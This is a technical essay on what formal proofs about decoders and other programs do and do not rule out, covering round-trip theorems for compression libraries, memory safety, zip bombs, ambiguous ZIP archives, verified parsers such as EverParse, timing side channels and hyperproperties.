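3. From any row, whatever bits come next, the decompressor moves to a row that exists.
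4. For each symbol with a non-zero probability, and each row x, exactly one of the symbol's rows can lead to x.

The third part holds for every sequence of bits, including those that no working compressor would write, so a malicious file cannot make the decompressor look up a row outside the table. lean-zip's round trip does not give this protection.

Several AI models could prove all this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota on a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change the table-building code because Langley had written much of it in an imperative style, which is harder to reason about in Lean. He confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs and that they contained no gaps, but he did not publish the code. A single function is a much smaller job than lean-zip, so the 20-minute time is weak evidence of how much faster the models had become since February. *lean-zstd*, a project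 that split off from lean-zip, has its own Zstandard decompressor with proofs.

ImperialViolet also reports that seL4's engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. *Why Lean?* estimates a similar ratio for lean-zip, between 6 and 20. Proofs still take more work than design and programming, but an AI can now do most of that work.

The four parts of Langley's theorem still don't determine the table, because none of them depends on the order of the rows. In his example, row 0 outputs A and row 3 outputs D. Swapping the two rows gives a table that satisfies all four parts but outputs D where it should output A. The 16 rows are all different, so they can be ordered in 16! (about 21 trillion) ways, and the Zstandard standard prescribes just one. A table-building function that always fails would satisfy the theorem too. The standard includes three sample tables,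 and Langley uses them as ordinary tests.

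## Which kinds of bug a proved property excludes

The programming language excludes some kinds of bug regardless of what anyone has proved about the program, and a check that functions always finish excludes others. In software like lean-zip, the round-trip theorem provides only part of the protection against bugs, though people can easily give it credit for the rest.

### Lost and altered data

The theorem adds a guarantee that data comes back unchanged after compression and decompression. The widely used C library for Zstandard once had a bug that violated this property. According to Phoronix's *Zstd 1.5.5 Released With Corruption Fix, Improved Performance In Some Scenarios*, the bug could corrupt data at high compression settings, and continuous fuzzing missed it for months. The Zstandard release notes explain that many conditions had to hold at the same time to trigger it. A Google engineer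 who looks after a vast amount of data eventually found a case because a checksum had exposed it.

Tests miss such bugs because random inputs rarely trigger them. Suppose a bug needs four independent conditions, each of which holds for one random input in a thousand. Random testing would trigger it about once in 10¹² runs, which would take about 20 years at the speed of the fuzzers that tested lean-zip. Real fuzzers do better than chance because they favour inputs that reach new code, but this helps little in finding a rare combination of ordinary conditions.

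A proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original rules out even rare bugs that alter the data, since a single covered input that came back altered would make the theorem false. Checksums are still useful because the theorem doesn't cover a file that a failing disk damages after compression.

### Memory errors

The C language lets a program read or write past the end of an array, or keep using memory after freeing it, when other data may already be there. Attackers can use either mistake to read secrets or take control of the program.

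zlib, the C library that lean-zip reimplements, still has such bugs after three decades. Roelofs and Adler (2026), in *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, list nine security fixes to the core library in version 1.4, released on 4 November. Eight of them concern memory: the code could read or write outside the proper area, or copy memory that it had never filled. In one case, a function could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

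Languages handle an out-of-bounds array index differently, as ImperialViolet explains. In C the behaviour is undefined, meaning the language places no limits on what the program does next. Most newer languages check the index at runtime and either report an error or return an optional value that may be empty. Before the program runs, Lean can also require a proof that the index is in bounds.

Langley's Zstandard decompressor contains a small example. One type of block represents a single byte repeated many times, and the decompressor reads that byte from position 0 of the block's contents. This would go wrong if the contents were empty. Lean accepts the line because of two facts:

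- The function that reads from the file returns exactly as many bytes as the program requests, or else reports an error.
- For this type of block, the program always requests one byte.

Neither fact depends on who made the file, so the proof holds for malicious files as well.

Programmers can skip proving that an array index is within bounds by putting an exclamation mark after the index. Lean then checks the index at run time and gives a "panic" message if the check fails. The program still never accesses memory outside the array, but when the check fails, it doesn't do what its author wanted.

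Lean counts the references to each object and frees the object only when none remain, to prevent the use of freed memory. The C code behind PHP, a language that runs many websites, has no such guarantee. PHP gives each web request its own area of memory and frees the whole area when the request ends. *The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) describes a cache of time zones that still pointed into a freed area. The bug is rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity because an attacker might use it to run code on the server.

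Bergmann found a leftover pointer in PHP with a partial specification, which requires that once a request is over, no surviving word of memory contains an address in the area that PHP has just released. The specification doesn't mention time zones or the correct output of any request. PHP had more than 20,000 test files and a fuzzer, but the fuzzer sent only one request at a time, and a leftover pointer does no harm until a later request uses it. Bergmann wrote the rule after PHP fixed two critical bugs in October, and built a tool that checks it after every request. The tool covers only the requests that somebody runs, whereas a language guarantee covers them all.

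A language's guarantee covers only code written in that language, not the code underneath. PHP programmers can therefore still be exposed to memory errors even though they never free memory by hand, and Lean's guarantee likewise did not prevent a buffer overflow in its runtime.

A proof can give a C program the same protection. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists the bugs that the proof about this operating-system kernel excludes as a by-product, including buffer overflows, memory leaks and arithmetic overflow. The specification didn't have to include "no buffer overflows" because anything might happen after an out-of-bounds write in C, so proving what the kernel does next requires first proving that such writes never occur.

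### Endless loops

A program can be free of memory errors and still hang. Python checks every array index, but its standard tool for reading tar archives had a bug that let a malicious archive send the tool into an endless loop. *CVE-2025-8194 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attributes the loop to negative offsets, which the tool accepted without an error. A negative offset can make the tool go back to a part of the archive it has already read.

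Lean checks that recursive functions stop, more to keep its logic sound than to make programs reliable. If a function could call itself forever, a proof could too, and "P is true because P is true" would count as a proof of P. A programmer can prove that a function stops by adding a fuel counter, or by showing that each call works on a smaller piece of the input or that some other quantity falls with every call and can't fall forever.

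For an archive reader, the quantity that must decrease could be the number of bytes left to read. A negative offset would increase it, so the proof of termination would fail until the programmer added a check that the reader always moves forward. The failed proof would have exposed the tar bug before anyone ran the program.

Programmers can also opt out of this protection by marking a function "partial". The function then runs normally, but almost nothing about it can be proved. Langley's decompressor reads blocks in a "while true" loop, which Lean accepts without evidence that it ends. A proof that decoding the encoder's output returns the original data does exclude endless loops on that output, because the decoder has to finish to return anything.

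Some serious bugs are possible even with all three kinds of protection. The same zlib release fixed a bug in miniunz, a small program for unpacking ZIP archives, that let the program write files anywhere on the disk on Windows. It could do this without altering the data, misusing memory or looping forever, so excluding the bug requires a theorem about where the program may write files.

| Kind of bug | Example | What excludes it |
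|---|---|---|
| Lost or altered data | Corruption at high settings in Zstandard | A round-trip theorem |
| Access outside an array | 8 MB written past a buffer in zlib | A memory-safe language, or a proof about the C code |
| Use of freed memory | The time-zone cache in PHP | A memory-safe language, or a proof about the C code |
| Endless loop | Negative offsets in Python's tar reader | A termination check |
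| File written to the wrong place | miniunz on Windows | A theorem about file locations |

### How a lax specification can exclude code injection

The most dangerous attacks, known as code injection, make a program run instructions that the attacker supplies. A buffer overflow can do this if the extra bytes land where the program keeps its instructions. A website that pastes a visitor's text into a database command can also run part of that text. Attackers have also created new behaviour by combining fragments of a program's own code. A specification that forbade each technique by name would be out of date whenever somebody invented another.

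In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026), Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on machine-checked proofs, argues that no such list is necessary. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Take a program with a proof that it meets its specification. The specification can be very lax, but it must forbid at least one behaviour, which Chlipala calls BAD.
2. Suppose that an attacker has a way to make the program run any code.
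3. The attacker could then upload code that does BAD, and the program would violate its specification.
4. The proof shows that the program never violates its specification, so the attacker has no such way.

Proving even a lax specification can rule out attacks that run arbitrary code. Chlipala gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers. A strict specification would require the correct sum for every request, while a lax one would require only that the outputs be positive. A service that always returns 1 satisfies the lax specification without adding anything. But an attacker who could run any code on the service could make it return 0, which violates both specifications, so a proof of either one excludes the attack.

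The idea is older than the post, and Chlipala credits it to discussions of seL4. An early account by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, concludes that no foreign code can run as part of seL4 unless the specification explicitly allows it. That specification covers the kernel's behaviour in detail, and Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* says the theorem shows that the kernel does what the specification describes "and nothing more". Chlipala's version needs a far less detailed specification, because forbidding a single behaviour is enough.

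He extends the argument to other kinds of attack. Suppose a bug makes an online shopping agent repeat its last order forever. The bug violates a strict rule that the user must approve every order. It also violates a lax rule that no order may exceed the user's credit limit, because a proof must cover the case where the last order was enormous.

### What the argument needs

The lax rule for the adding service applies to every request, including any that an attacker designs. The round-trip property, decode(encode(x)) = x, covers only strings the encoder can produce, and an attacker can send others. Chlipala doesn't discuss round trips, but this limit follows from the definition. A decoder could return the right message for every string the encoder can produce and run any other string as a program. It would satisfy the property, yet anyone could take it over with one malformed file. Step 3 of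 the argument fails here because the property doesn't restrict what the decoder does with that file.

The 8 MB overrun in zlib fits this pattern. It happened only when a header gave an invalid window size (the window is the stretch of earlier data that the decompressor can copy from). A correct compressor never writes such a header, so proving the round trip would not have ruled out the bug.

The round-trip equation describes one encoding followed by one decoding, with no earlier requests. It therefore doesn't rule out injected code that could stay in memory and corrupt the next valid message. A theorem would exclude that only if it covered a running service through any sequence of requests. This limit matters for bugs like the PHP one, which did harm only when one request followed another in the same process.

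The round-trip theorem can't rule out code injection in lean-zip, but the decompressor's type can. Even a type signature is a specification, as Computer Things, a software newsletter, explains with a function that adds 1 to an integer. Its type, Int → Int, means that the result is an integer for every integer input. The type of lean-zip's decompressor means that any sequence of bytes, however malformed, leads to either a sequence of bytes or an error. Lean also marks the types of functions that read files or use the network, and the decompressor's type has no such mark. Opening a network connection can therefore serve as BAD in Chlipala's argument, which then works for lean-zip with the type as the specification. This protection comes from Lean and would be there without the round-trip theorem.

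To rule out code injection, a specification has to cover the effects that injected code could have. Suppose a service that adds numbers has two isolated parts, one that does the sums and a small filter that replaces any answer below 1 with 1. It is easy to prove that the service outputs only positive numbers, and the proof doesn't depend on how the first part works. An attacker who takes over that part still can't make the service output 0, so the proof doesn't rule out the takeover. The attacker may then be able to copy files or attack other computers, which the specification doesn't cover.

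Systems often combine verified and unverified code. seL4's developers recommend running large, unverified programs on top of the kernel, isolated from the critical parts. For example, a buffer overflow in the audio driver may stop the sound but leaves the critical components working. An attacker could run any code inside that driver while every theorem about the kernel remained true. If the driver controls a microphone in a private office, this could be a serious breach. The proof excludes attacker control only over the behaviour that the specification restricts, and the owner may care about more than that.

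Smaller faults can also survive a lax rule. A service can satisfy "only positive numbers" even if a bug lets an attacker change its answer to 2 + 2 from 4 to 5, or crashes it before it answers. The shopping agent can repeat an order without breaking the spending rule as long as there is credit left. Chlipala shows that a lax specification can exclude complete control by an attacker, but excluding these smaller faults takes a stricter one.

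Finally, the proof has to describe the machine closely enough for an injection to count as a violation. The overflow in Lean's runtime, for example, violated none of lean-zip's theorems. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues that a proof closes the gap between the specification and the program, but that attackers can still exploit the gap between the specification and the world, or side channels such as timing, which Chlipala also acknowledges. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) reviews such attacks on systems that accept untrusted programs if they come with a proof of safety. Some exploit differences between the real computer's memory and the proof's model of it.

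## Hostile inputs on which the specification is silent

A decoder may receive any string at all, often from somebody its user has never met. The possible strings fall into three groups:

- output of the decoder's own encoder
- valid strings from other encoders, which follow the format although this encoder would never write them
- malformed strings, which break the format's rules

The round-trip property covers only the encoder's own output, but an attacker can choose from the other two groups.

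Other encoders can produce far more valid strings than the encoder itself does. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996), the standard for Deflate, lets a compressor split data into blocks of almost any size. Blocks can be empty, so every message has infinitely many valid encodings. lean-zip's round-trip theorem covers at most 256 of them for each message, one per level.

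The standard also allows a compressor to use only part of the format but requires a decompressor to accept all of it. Suppose a compressor stores everything in uncompressed blocks, and its decompressor can read only those blocks. The pair satisfies the round-trip property and the compressor complies with the standard, but the decompressor fails on almost every gzip file made by other compressors.

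Malformed strings are easy to produce. Every Deflate block begins with three bits, two of which give the compression method. One of the four possible values for those two bits is an error, so a quarter of random strings are malformed from the start.

### Crashes and wrong answers

A decoder should return an error when given a malformed string, but the round-trip property also allows it to crash or to return a wrong message as if decoding had succeeded. The wrong message can be worse, because the calling program has no sign of a problem.

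Roelofs and Adler list a bug of this kind among the security fixes in zlib's November release. Deutsch forbids copying instructions that reach back past the start of the output, but zlib's inflateBack function did not detect them and copied memory it had never filled.

Suppose a decompressor doesn't check that copy distances stay within the output already written, and it receives a file whose first instruction is to go back 1,000 bytes and copy 258. The output then begins with 258 bytes of whatever that memory held before. If a website decompresses uploaded files and shows users the result, an attacker might see part of another user's data. No correct compressor writes such an instruction, so proving that decompressing a compressed file returns the original would not have exposed the bug.

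Checksums don't solve this problem. The one in a gzip file misses only about one in 4.3 billion random errors, but an attacker can compute the right checksum for any content. Adler, who co-wrote zlib, publishes a program that finds which bits of a message to change to give it a chosen checksum.

The manual page for zlib contains an informal promise that the library "should never crash even in the case of corrupted input". This means that decode(y) should return a message or an error for every string y. The round-trip theorem doesn't express this, because it quantifies over messages rather than strings.

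Neither statement implies the other. A decoder that always returns an error keeps the manual's promise but fails the round trip. A decoder that crashes on every string outside the encoder's range can pass the round trip but breaks the promise. The manual's promise also allows wrong answers, since a decoder can return another user's data without crashing.

zlib's manual supports its promise by saying that the decoder checks the data for consistency, but it offers no proof. zlib's November release also fixes a memory error in inflateSync, the function that programs use to skip damaged data. A similar promise for lean-zip's decompressor has stronger support from Lean's types, but the library's unverified archive reader still crashed when a file made it request too much memory.

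### Questions the Deflate standard leaves open

It is not always clear which strings are malformed. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* lists 11 places where the standard leaves some doubt about what a file may contain. Nayuki wrote a decompressor from the standard alone, without looking at existing programs.

Most of these inputs involve code tables. A compressed block can define its own table by listing the length of each codeword. If the codewords need more than the available code space, the table is clearly invalid. But two four-bit codewords use only 2 of the 16 possible four-bit patterns, leaving 14 with no meaning. The standard doesn't settle whether a decompressor should reject this table. A decompressor that accepts it must still handle any of the 14 patterns that appear.

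The list of lengths can also contain an instruction to repeat the previous length. An attacker can put this instruction first, where there is no previous length to repeat. A decompressor could report an error, assume a length of zero or use whatever happens to be in memory.

Another case is the code for copying between 227 and 257 bytes. Five extra bits give the exact number, but they have 32 possible values and this range needs only 31. The last value would mean 258, which already has its own code. One decompressor may copy 258 bytes when a file uses this value, while another may report an error.

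Deflate's built-in table gives codewords to the symbols 286 and 287, although only the symbols from 257 to 285 stand for lengths. Deutsch writes that these two values "will never actually occur". Compliant compressors never write them, but an attacker can produce symbol 286 by writing the eight bits 11000110. A C program that doesn't check for this might then look up symbol 286 in an array of 29 lengths and read past the end.

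Tolerating unusual input also has risks. Nayuki asks whether a file may declare more than 286 length and literal codes, since the field for this number allows up to 288. zlib normally rejects such files, but an optional setting accepts them to accommodate a bug in PKZIP, an early ZIP program. Roelofs and Adler report that with this setting, zlib's code tables were slightly too small until the November release.

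The round-trip property holds whatever a decompressor does in these cases, provided its compressor avoids them. Anyone who describes Deflate as a set of message-string pairs must settle every case, because each pair is either in the set or not. Senjak and Hofmann wrote their description partly because they found the standard hard to read and confusing in several places.

### Small files that expand enormously

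Zip bombs, or decompression bombs, contain perfectly valid compressed data, but they can fill the memory or disk of whoever opens them.

zlib's *Technical Details* derives the maximum ratio for Deflate. One copying instruction produces at most 258 bytes. It needs one codeword for the length and another for the distance, and each takes at least one bit. Two bits can therefore produce 258 bytes, and one byte of compressed data can produce 4 × 258 = 1,032. In a test, 50 MB of zeros compressed to about 49 KB, close to this limit of 1,032 to 1. Ordinary data usually shrinks by a factor of between two and five.

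Earlier zip bombs got around the limit by nesting ZIP files. The best known, 42.zip, is 42,374 bytes long and expands to 4.5 million gigabytes if a program unpacks all six layers, but most programs unpack only one, which gives 0.6 MB. *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) presents an archive of exactly the same size that expands in a single pass to 5.5 GB, about 129,000 times its size.

A ZIP archive ends with a directory that lists the files and where each one starts. Fifield's directory lists 250 files that all share the same compressed data. That data is 21,179 bytes and expands to 21.8 MB, so extracting all 250 files produces 5.5 GB.

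Files that share data still need separate headers, because ZIP readers expect each file's header just before its data. Fifield puts all the headers in a row, followed by the shared data. The start of an uncompressed Deflate block sits between each header and the next, and tells the decompressor to copy the next header into the output as ordinary data. The decompressor copies each remaining header this way until it reaches the shared data.

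The output is largest when headers take up about half the archive and the shared piece takes up the other half. Doubling the archive then doubles both the number of files and the size of each, so the output quadruples. Near the limits of the ZIP format, Fifield's 10 MB archive expands to 281 TB.

The data for each file are valid Deflate, so a decompressor with a complete proof of correctness would expand all 250. Deutsch's standard requires decompressors to accept blocks of any size, so one that stops early does not strictly comply. Programmers set limits anyway. *I Came to Drop Bombs* (Marie, 2016) gives a short Python function that stops after 1,024,000 bytes and reports a possible bomb if any input is left. For archives, the limit has to apply to the total, because every file in Fifield's smaller archive would pass a limit of 100 MB per file.

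### Two programs that read one archive differently

A hostile file can also do harm without making any program crash or run out of space. For example, an attack gets through if a company's email scanner extracts a harmless document from a ZIP attachment but an employee's computer extracts a malicious program from the same file.

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such disagreements are possible. The researchers collected 50 ZIP readers in 19 programming languages and built a fuzzer, *ZipDiff*, which alters archives, gives each one to all 50 readers and compares the extracted files. This method doesn't need a definition of the right answer, because any difference shows that the archive is ambiguous.

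All 50 readers can extract an ordinary archive. You and colleagues found 14 types of ambiguity, 10 of them new, in altered archives. They then made sample archives for each type and report that 1,221 of the 1,225 possible pairs of readers disagreed on at least one type. The other four pairs agreed on these samples but may disagree on other archives.

A ZIP archive stores some facts twice, so the copies can differ. For example, a file's name is in both the directory and the header before the file's data. When Fifield made an archive in which the two names differed, the standard Unix unzip program gave a warning and used the name in the directory, while Python's ZIP module refused to extract the file. Some programs read an archive from the front without consulting the directory, so they can extract a file that the directory doesn't list.

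"My ZIP isn't your ZIP" demonstrates five practical attacks. One, for example, got files past secure email gateways, and another altered signed Java programs in a way that still passed the signature check in Spring Boot, a popular Java framework. Gmail paid a reward for the findings, and Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot issued official vulnerability notices.

The problem has continued. Roelofs and Adler report that until November 2026, crafted archives could make minizip, the ZIP reader distributed with zlib, list different files than other readers did. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security work, reports several vulnerabilities in how Python software has handled ZIP and tar archives since 2024. It points out that programs often have to support old features and bugs for a long time.

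Round-trip proofs would not prevent these disagreements. Each of the 50 readers could be proved to recover whatever its own ZIP writer archives, but the proofs would not cover the ambiguous archives, because the writers would not produce them. Testing one reader at a time cannot reveal a disagreement either, unless the tester already knows which answer is right, and the ZIP specification is too imprecise to settle every case.

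### Properties that cover every string

Excluding these failures takes theorems about every string the decoder might receive. Let F be the format, meaning the set of all pairs (x, y) in which the string y is a valid code for the message x. Three properties are useful:

1. **Always an answer.** For every string y, decode(y) finishes and returns either a message or an error.
2. **Exactly the format.** For every x and y, decode(y) = ok x ⇔ (x, y) ∈ F.
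3. **An output limit.** With a limit of m bytes, decode(y, m) = ok x ⇔ (x, y) ∈ F ∧ size(x) ≤ m.

Requiring the decoder to always return an answer rules out crashes and endless loops. Requiring it to accept exactly the strings in the format rules out both wrong answers and the rejection of valid strings. In the earlier example with eight codewords, 625 decoders could satisfy the round trip with one encoder, but fixing the format leaves only one.

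Two decoders that both accept exactly the format F will also agree on every input, provided that no string in F stands for two messages. If one decoder returns x for the string y, then (x, y) is in F, so the other must return x too. If one returns an error, F contains no pair with y, so the other must also return an error.

The round trip then requires only that the encoder write valid codes. If (x, encode(x)) is in F for every message x, decoding encode(x) must return x. A theorem about the format is therefore more useful than the round trip alone, but somebody has to define F, including every case the published standard leaves open.

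The output limit replaces the second property, because a decoder can't both return a valid 281 TB message and refuse to. A useful theorem would also require the decoder to stop as soon as the output passes the limit. Otherwise, a decoder could expand the whole bomb, measure it and only then return an error, which would satisfy the formula but fill a real computer's memory.

Some programmers object to such strictness because real files often break the rules and users still want to open them. Postel's principle, an old piece of advice for internet software, is to be conservative in what one sends and liberal in what one accepts. In slides for a 2025 meeting on internet standards, Ramananandro and colleagues keep the first half but advise programmers to be "paranoid" about what they receive. A compromise is to add the most common faulty files to F and define what they mean, so that decoders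 can accept them and interpret them the same way.

### A verified checker for network packets

EverParse, the Microsoft Research tool that generates decoders with proofs, already provides much of this for network packets. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro et al., 2022) describes a version for large C programs that have no proofs of their own. It begins with a bug in the Linux code that reads the headers of internet packets. The code had been in the kernel for about 20 years when developers added a missing check in 2019. Without that check, an attacker might have been able to make the kernel access memory outside an array.

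With EverParse, a programmer describes the format in a language called 3D, which resembles C's type definitions. The tool turns the description into C code that checks whether a string is valid, along with a proof about that code. For example, a description might require a four-byte value to be 0, 3 or 4. Of the 4.3 billion possible four-byte strings, the checker accepts the three that encode those values and rejects the rest.

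EverParse also looks for mistakes in the description itself. Suppose a message contains two 32-bit numbers, and the second must exceed the first by at least n. The obvious rule is

second − first ≥ n

But if the numbers are 5 and 3, the subtraction wraps around to 4,294,967,294, and the message passes for almost any n. EverParse rejects this description until the programmer adds a condition before the subtraction requiring the first number to be no greater than the second.

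Microsoft uses EverParse's generated code in Hyper-V, which runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, the host. A customer who controls one virtual machine might send malformed packets to take over the host. The attacker may also be able to change a packet while the host reads it, for example by raising a length from 100 to 100,000 just after the host checks it. EverParse proves that its checkers read each byte at most once, so they can't check one value and then use another.

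Code generated by EverParse now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Ramananandro and colleagues, this code accepts every valid packet, rejects every malformed one, and has no buffer or integer overflows. EverParse generates 30,000 lines of C from about 6,000 lines of format descriptions. Verification takes 82 seconds, and the checks add less than 2% to the running time.

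The checkers don't need an output limit because, as Ramananandro and colleagues explain on Microsoft's research blog, they read the packet without copying it. Nested formats pose a different danger. In CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON, lists can contain other lists, and a decoder that calls itself at every level may crash on a message with a million levels. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* presents a verified CBOR library that needs only a fixed amount of stack memory, however deep the nesting. Project Everest's *Verified efficient parsing for binary data formats* notes that the library doesn't yet support some parts of CBOR, such as floating-point numbers.

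Programmers can attach small pieces of code that copy fields out of a packet as the checker reads it. Swamy and colleagues prove that this code is memory-safe, but they don't specify what it should compute, so it could copy the wrong field.

People also have to write the format descriptions, often from long standards or old code. Ramananandro and colleagues used AI agents to draft descriptions for 20 network protocols. Their system generates test packets and uses them to compare the new checker with an existing parser, but they still consider human review necessary. If the existing parser wrongly accepts a malformed packet, the comparison will favour a description that accepts it too.

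## Running time, memory use and secrecy

A decoder can return the right answer for every string and still be unsafe to use. It might take a week to decode some strings, fill the computer's memory to produce a one-byte answer, or run slightly longer when a secret key contains more 1s. A specification that lists only inputs and acceptable outputs does not restrict any of these behaviors. Jaeger and Hardin (2009) explain in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* that formal methods usually compare programs as black boxes, so any two correct sorting programs count as equal.

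The states a program passes through during a run can matter too. Jaeger and Hardin give the example of an airlock whose two doors must never be open together. In the B method, a system for developing verified software, such a rule applies only before and after each operation. A program could open both doors, wait, and lock one again before the operation ends, and its proof would still be valid.

### Correct programs that are slow

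The complete specification of sorting fixes the output for every list of integers but doesn't limit the work a program does to produce it. Insertion sort needs n − 1 comparisons for a list that is already in order, but n(n − 1)/2 for a list in reverse order. For a million numbers, that is about a million comparisons in the first case and 500 billion in the second. An attacker who supplies the list can choose reverse order to slow the program down. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, never needs more than 20 million comparisons for a list of that length.

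To prove such a limit, the programmer has to make the cost part of what the program returns. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, a plan for a library of computer science in Lean, do this by having each function return its result together with a count. When one function calls another, the counts add up. The programmer marks each step that should raise the count by one. With a mark on every comparison, the theorem about merge sort is that, for every list of length n,

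comparisons ≤ n × ⌈log₂ n⌉

Repeatedly halving a list of n elements until only single elements remain takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, and the merges in each round need fewer than n comparisons in total. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer can put the marks in the wrong places. Their merge sort also has no marks on the steps that cut a list in half, so the theorem doesn't limit the time those steps take.

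*Order Maintenance in Worst-Case Constant Time, Verified* (Firsov, 2026) removes this weakness by having the interpreter that runs the program count every instruction. The program keeps a sequence of elements and gives each one a number so that it can report which of two comes first. Repeated insertions in the same place can use up the available numbers. If the numbers 8 and 16 are next to each other in the sequence, the first element inserted directly after the 8 gets 12, the next gets 10, and the next gets 9, which leaves no whole number for another. Renumbering everything at once would make that insertion very slow. Firsov's program spreads the renumbering over later insertions, and the Lean proof shows that every operation takes at most a fixed number of steps, however long the sequence is.

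That theorem would mean little on its own, because Firsov's model of the computer counts arithmetic on numbers of any length as one step. A program could use fractions as labels, since there is always another fraction between any two, and still satisfy the theorem with labels a million bits long after a million insertions in one place. No real computer compares such labels in one step, so Firsov also proves a limit on the size of the numbers, which is 3,718 bits for the millionth operation.

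The proved maximum is 1,133,561,742 steps per operation. An unverified version of the same algorithm takes about a millionth of a second for a typical insertion, so the theorem's limit is too loose to predict actual speed. It does guarantee that the number of steps per operation stays below a fixed limit as the sequence grows. The memory theorem is also loose, allowing 40,000 cells in the main arrays for each element of capacity, and it leaves out some other tables. Writing a proof on paper before the Lean version exposed a mistake about resource use that extensive testing had missed.

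Converting even a tight limit on steps into a limit on seconds requires an assumption about the hardware. *CrossCheck I* (2026), which proves cost limits for ordinary imperative programs, lists among its unproved hypotheses that one unit of cost takes one unit of time on the target machine.

### Timing that depends on a secret

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura imagines an AI rewriting a library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The new code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on bits of the secret key.

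A branch that depends on a secret key can reveal the key through timing. Some encryption methods go through the key one bit at a time. If the program does an extra multiplication for each 1 and skips it for each 0, the key 1111 takes three more multiplications than the key 1000. The answers are correct for both keys, but an attacker who times many messages may learn how many 1s the key has, and sometimes much more.

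The usual defence is constant-time programming. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025) point out in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* that the name is misleading, because the rule restricts how data flows and doesn't require every run to take the same time. Their definition uses a leakage trace, which records every memory address the program reads or writes and the outcome of every conditional jump, but not the values stored at those addresses. A deterministic program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs have identical leakage traces, whatever the secrets are.

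A long message can therefore take longer to process than a short one, provided its length is public. De Moura's branch breaks the rule because its outcome changes with the key. Using part of the key to choose a table entry also breaks it, even without a branch, because the memory address changes with the key.

Tests that look only at outputs can't detect the leak, which de Moura calls "invisible to testing", but other tests can. The tool dudect times a program on many inputs and looks for statistical differences. *DALC-CT* (2026) compares the instructions a program executes on different inputs, and detected the leak in every leaky example tested. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software with proofs in Ada/SPARK, a language for high-assurance programs. Proofs about outputs don't detect timing leaks, so their code also had to pass dudect and a similar tool.

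Proving constant-time behaviour avoids the usual limits of testing only if the leakage trace includes everything that affects timing. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) describes two effects that have been missed. HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, assumes that multiplication takes the same time for all numbers, which is false on some ARM and older Intel-type processors. Spectre attacks exploit processors that predict the outcome of a branch and start work based on that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave evidence of a secret in its cache. A program can therefore follow the constant-time rule exactly and still leak secrets.

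### Why one run cannot show a leak

Suppose a program has access to a secret digit h, and its specification is to return any digit from 0 to 9. One program always returns 4, and another returns h. If the secret is 4, both return 4, and that run doesn't show which program reveals the secret. If the secret is changed to 7, the first program still returns 4 but the second returns 7, which shows that the second reveals it.

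In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) turn this observation into a general theory. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each of which is a set of runs, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on the system's other runs.

Like secrecy, "the mean response time over all runs is at most a second" is a hyperproperty, because a ten-second response may be acceptable if such responses are rare. "Every response takes less than a second" is an ordinary property, since a single slow run violates it.

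Ordinary proof methods still work for some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k unfinished runs are always enough to expose a violation of a hyperproperty, a system satisfies it exactly when k copies of the system running side by side satisfy a corresponding ordinary property. For constant-time behaviour, two copies are enough, and the proof must show that their leakage traces never differ when they have the same public inputs and different secrets.

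For other hyperproperties, no fixed number of copies is enough. Suppose a system splits a secret into shares, and anyone with all the shares can reconstruct it. With five shares, it may take five runs to show that the system reveals them all. If a rule covers any number of shares, there is no upper limit on the number of runs needed to show a violation.

### How secrecy gets lost on the way to a program

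Developers often turn a specification into a program in steps, each of which removes some of the permitted behaviour. This process, called refinement, preserves every ordinary property, because if all the runs a specification permits are acceptable, so are the runs that remain after each step.

Secrecy can disappear when a program implements a partial specification. Suppose h is a secret digit and the specification is "return any digit". This permits all 100 combinations of secret and output, so somebody who sees a 4 learns nothing about h. A program that returns h allows only 10 of those combinations, so a 4 reveals that h is 4. A program whose output depends only on h can assign outputs to the ten secrets in 10 billion ways. All of them satisfy the specification, but only the ten that always return the same digit reveal nothing about h.

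*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) discusses this problem under its usual name, the Refinement Paradox. Refinement can turn "choose v from T" into "set v to h", where v is visible, h is hidden and T contains all their possible values. McIver and Morgan say this isn't really a paradox, since traditional refinement doesn't preserve speed either.

A designer can introduce a leak without malice. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001), which credits Jacob with discussing the problem in 1989, gives an example with two public events, A and B, and one secret event, S. At first each can happen at most once, in any order, and an observer who sees only A and B can't tell whether S has happened. Then a designer makes the seemingly harmless decision that B may happen only after A or S. An observer who sees B without an earlier A now knows that S has happened.

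Clarkson and Schneider show that the hyperproperties always preserved when runs are removed are exactly the subset-closed ones. If a system satisfies a subset-closed hyperproperty, so does any system with only some of its runs. Subset-closed hyperproperties include every safety hyperproperty, meaning one for which a finite number of unfinished runs can expose any violation. One safety hyperproperty is observational determinism, which requires runs that look the same to the public at the start to keep looking the same.

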